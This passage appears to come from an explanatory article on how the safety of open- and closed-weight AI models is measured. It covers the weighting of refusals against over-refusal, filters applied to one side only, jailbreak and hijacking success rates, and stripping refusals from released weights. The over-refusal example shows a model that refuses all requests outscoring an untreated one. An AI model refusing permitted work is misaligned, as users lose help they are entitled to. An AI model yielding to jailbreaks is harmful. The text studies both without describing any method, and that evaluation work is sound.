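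Arena calls this version a preview. It compares all 15 open models on equal terms but includes no closed models, so it can't show whether open models do worse than closed ones.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Unlike the results above, the Safety Index takes over-refusal into account. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, introduced it on 1 December 2026 in *Toward a safer future*. The index combines four public evaluations with one of the firm's own, which tests whether refusals hold up under common attacks.

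The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns, in areas such as offensive hacking, child safety, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. It leaves out bias and privacy, where the right response depends more on judgement or context. For each kind of harm, the models get both harmful requests and harmless ones on the same subject. The score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless ones answered, and the first share counts for more.

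The choice of weight can change the ranking. A simple average of this kind is

$$\text{score} = wR + (1-w)C$$

where $R$ is the refusal rate on harmful requests, $C$ is the compliance rate on harmless ones, and $w$ is the weight on refusals. The table applies it to the distilled Qwen 7B and its repaired versions, using the results of Sun and colleagues and counting every harmful prompt handled safely as a refusal. The weights are only for illustration.

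| Model | Score with equal weights | Score with two thirds on refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 74 | 66 |
| SafeChain | 79 | 72 |
| STAR-1 | 80 | 85 |
| SAVeR² without the step against over-refusal | 76 | 83 |
| SAVeR² with the step | 87 | 90 |
| A model that refuses everything | 50 | 67 |

When the two rates are weighted equally, SafeChain and STAR-1 score almost the same. When refusals get two thirds of the weight, STAR-1 scores much higher than SafeChain, and a useless model that refuses everything scores slightly higher than the untreated one. Giving refusals more weight is defensible when the harms are this grave, but anyone choosing a model for ordinary work should look at the two rates separately.

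To imitate a motivated attacker, Artificial Analysis tested closed models through their developers' own services and ran open models locally, without classifiers to screen requests or responses. It also examined whether refusals came from the model or from the service around it, a distinction that most comparisons of open and closed models don't make.

### Filters on one side only

In its tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI likewise downloaded the Chinese models' weights and ran them without added filters, as someone hosting them would. For the refusal and hijacking tests, the American models had the filters that their developers include in the public versions, including classifiers for particular subjects.

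Whether this is fair depends on what the comparison is for.

| Purpose | Open model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| To learn what an attacker could get | Without filters | With the developer's filters |
| To learn how well the developer trained the model to refuse | Without filters | Without filters |
| To choose a model for a company's product | With the filters the company would use | With the developer's filters and any the company would add |

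CAISI's design suits the first purpose but not the second, because a filter alone can produce a gap as wide as the ones CAISI found. DeepSeek's own filter, for example, stopped most jailbreaks of R1 with no change to the weights. Some or all of the difference on biology between GLM-5.2 and the American models could therefore come from classifiers around the American models.

CAISI used versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the external filters switched off for its tests of ability. If it had also put the biology questions to those versions, it would have shown how much of the gap was due to filters and how much to training.

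The uneven set-up makes some results more convincing. GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests without a filter, so those refusals must come from its training. In the 2025 evaluation, gpt-oss is a partial control because its weights are open and CAISI could run it the same way as DeepSeek's models. A separate figure for gpt-oss would therefore be more useful than the average for the American models.

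In FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Struppek and colleagues sent all their requests through DeepSeek's official service, so any filtering the company applied there did not stop the attacks. R1's filter had performed much better in DeepSeek's own test, but that test used the company's consumer service and fixed templates.

### Private questions and interested testers

CAISI and Gray Swan keep their test questions private, which stops developers from training on them. Such training would lower a model's compliance rate without making it safer on other requests. But keeping the questions private also prevents outsiders from checking whether the requests were harmful or whether the judge was right. Researchers found AdvBench's duplicates and the mild prompts in other sets only because those sets were public. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 also omits how often its model judges agreed with people.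 Testers could publish that figure, along with results for each kind of request, without revealing the questions.

Many of the testers also have a stake in the result. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek in response to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs it to assess Chinese frontier models. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the findings showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes another reaction, that the evaluation "confirms what people have long warned" about Chinese models.

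Eric Hartford, who makes AI models, objected in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that NIST had turned open science into a security scare. He pointed out that the evaluation found no malicious code or backdoors and no sign that DeepSeek's models steal data. That is a fair reply to anyone who took the evaluation as proof of sabotage, but it doesn't affect the 94% figure, which measures how the model responds to malicious users.

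Companies on both sides of the debate over open models have commercial interests. Cisco tested eight open-weight models for *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) with AI Validation, part of its own security product. Artificial Analysis launched its index alongside a list of risks it had developed with Nvidia and Microsoft, and its other partners include Cisco and Gray Swan. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, argued in a report that Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 poses a major risk of cyberattacks, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is on the other side of that dispute and wants American companies to release more open models.

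A tester with a stake in the results can still be right, and the best check is whether testers with opposing interests agree. They largely agree on DeepSeek. DeepSeek had an incentive to report a low unsafe rate for R1, but in its own paper it reported 85.9% under jailbreaks without the filter, close to what NIST found for the next version. CAISI also reported results that favour a Chinese model. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, none of the public hijacking attacks succeeded, and the model resisted jailbreaks better than its Chinese rivals. The choice of what to test and how to announce the results seems more open to political influence than the measurements themselves.

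### After the weights are public

CAISI points out that prompt-only tests give only a lower bound on how easily someone can misuse an open model, because people who hold its weights can remove its refusals altogether. This limit applies even to GLM-5.2's good results, which matter most for people who use the model as released, including companies that build products on it and attackers with little skill or equipment.

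The developer of a closed model can also respond to a new jailbreak by changing the model or its filters, and can close the accounts of people who misuse it. The developer of an open model can fix the next version, but people can keep using the copies they already have.

Some developers have therefore tried to limit what their models can do. Moonshot removed data related to cyberattacks from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept general programming, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). A model that never learned a skill can't use it, even if it stops refusing harmful requests. But skill in programming and in planning long tasks carries over to hacking.

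The first independent results suggest that removing the data had a limited effect. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three simulated networks built for testing attacks. Claude Mythos 5, a closed model, dates from June 2026, and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights in November. Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid advancing the frontier of hacking ability, and matching a model about five months old is consistent with that. Nobody has published a comparison with a version of K3.1 Pro trained on the missing data, so it is unclear how much the removal reduced the model's ability.
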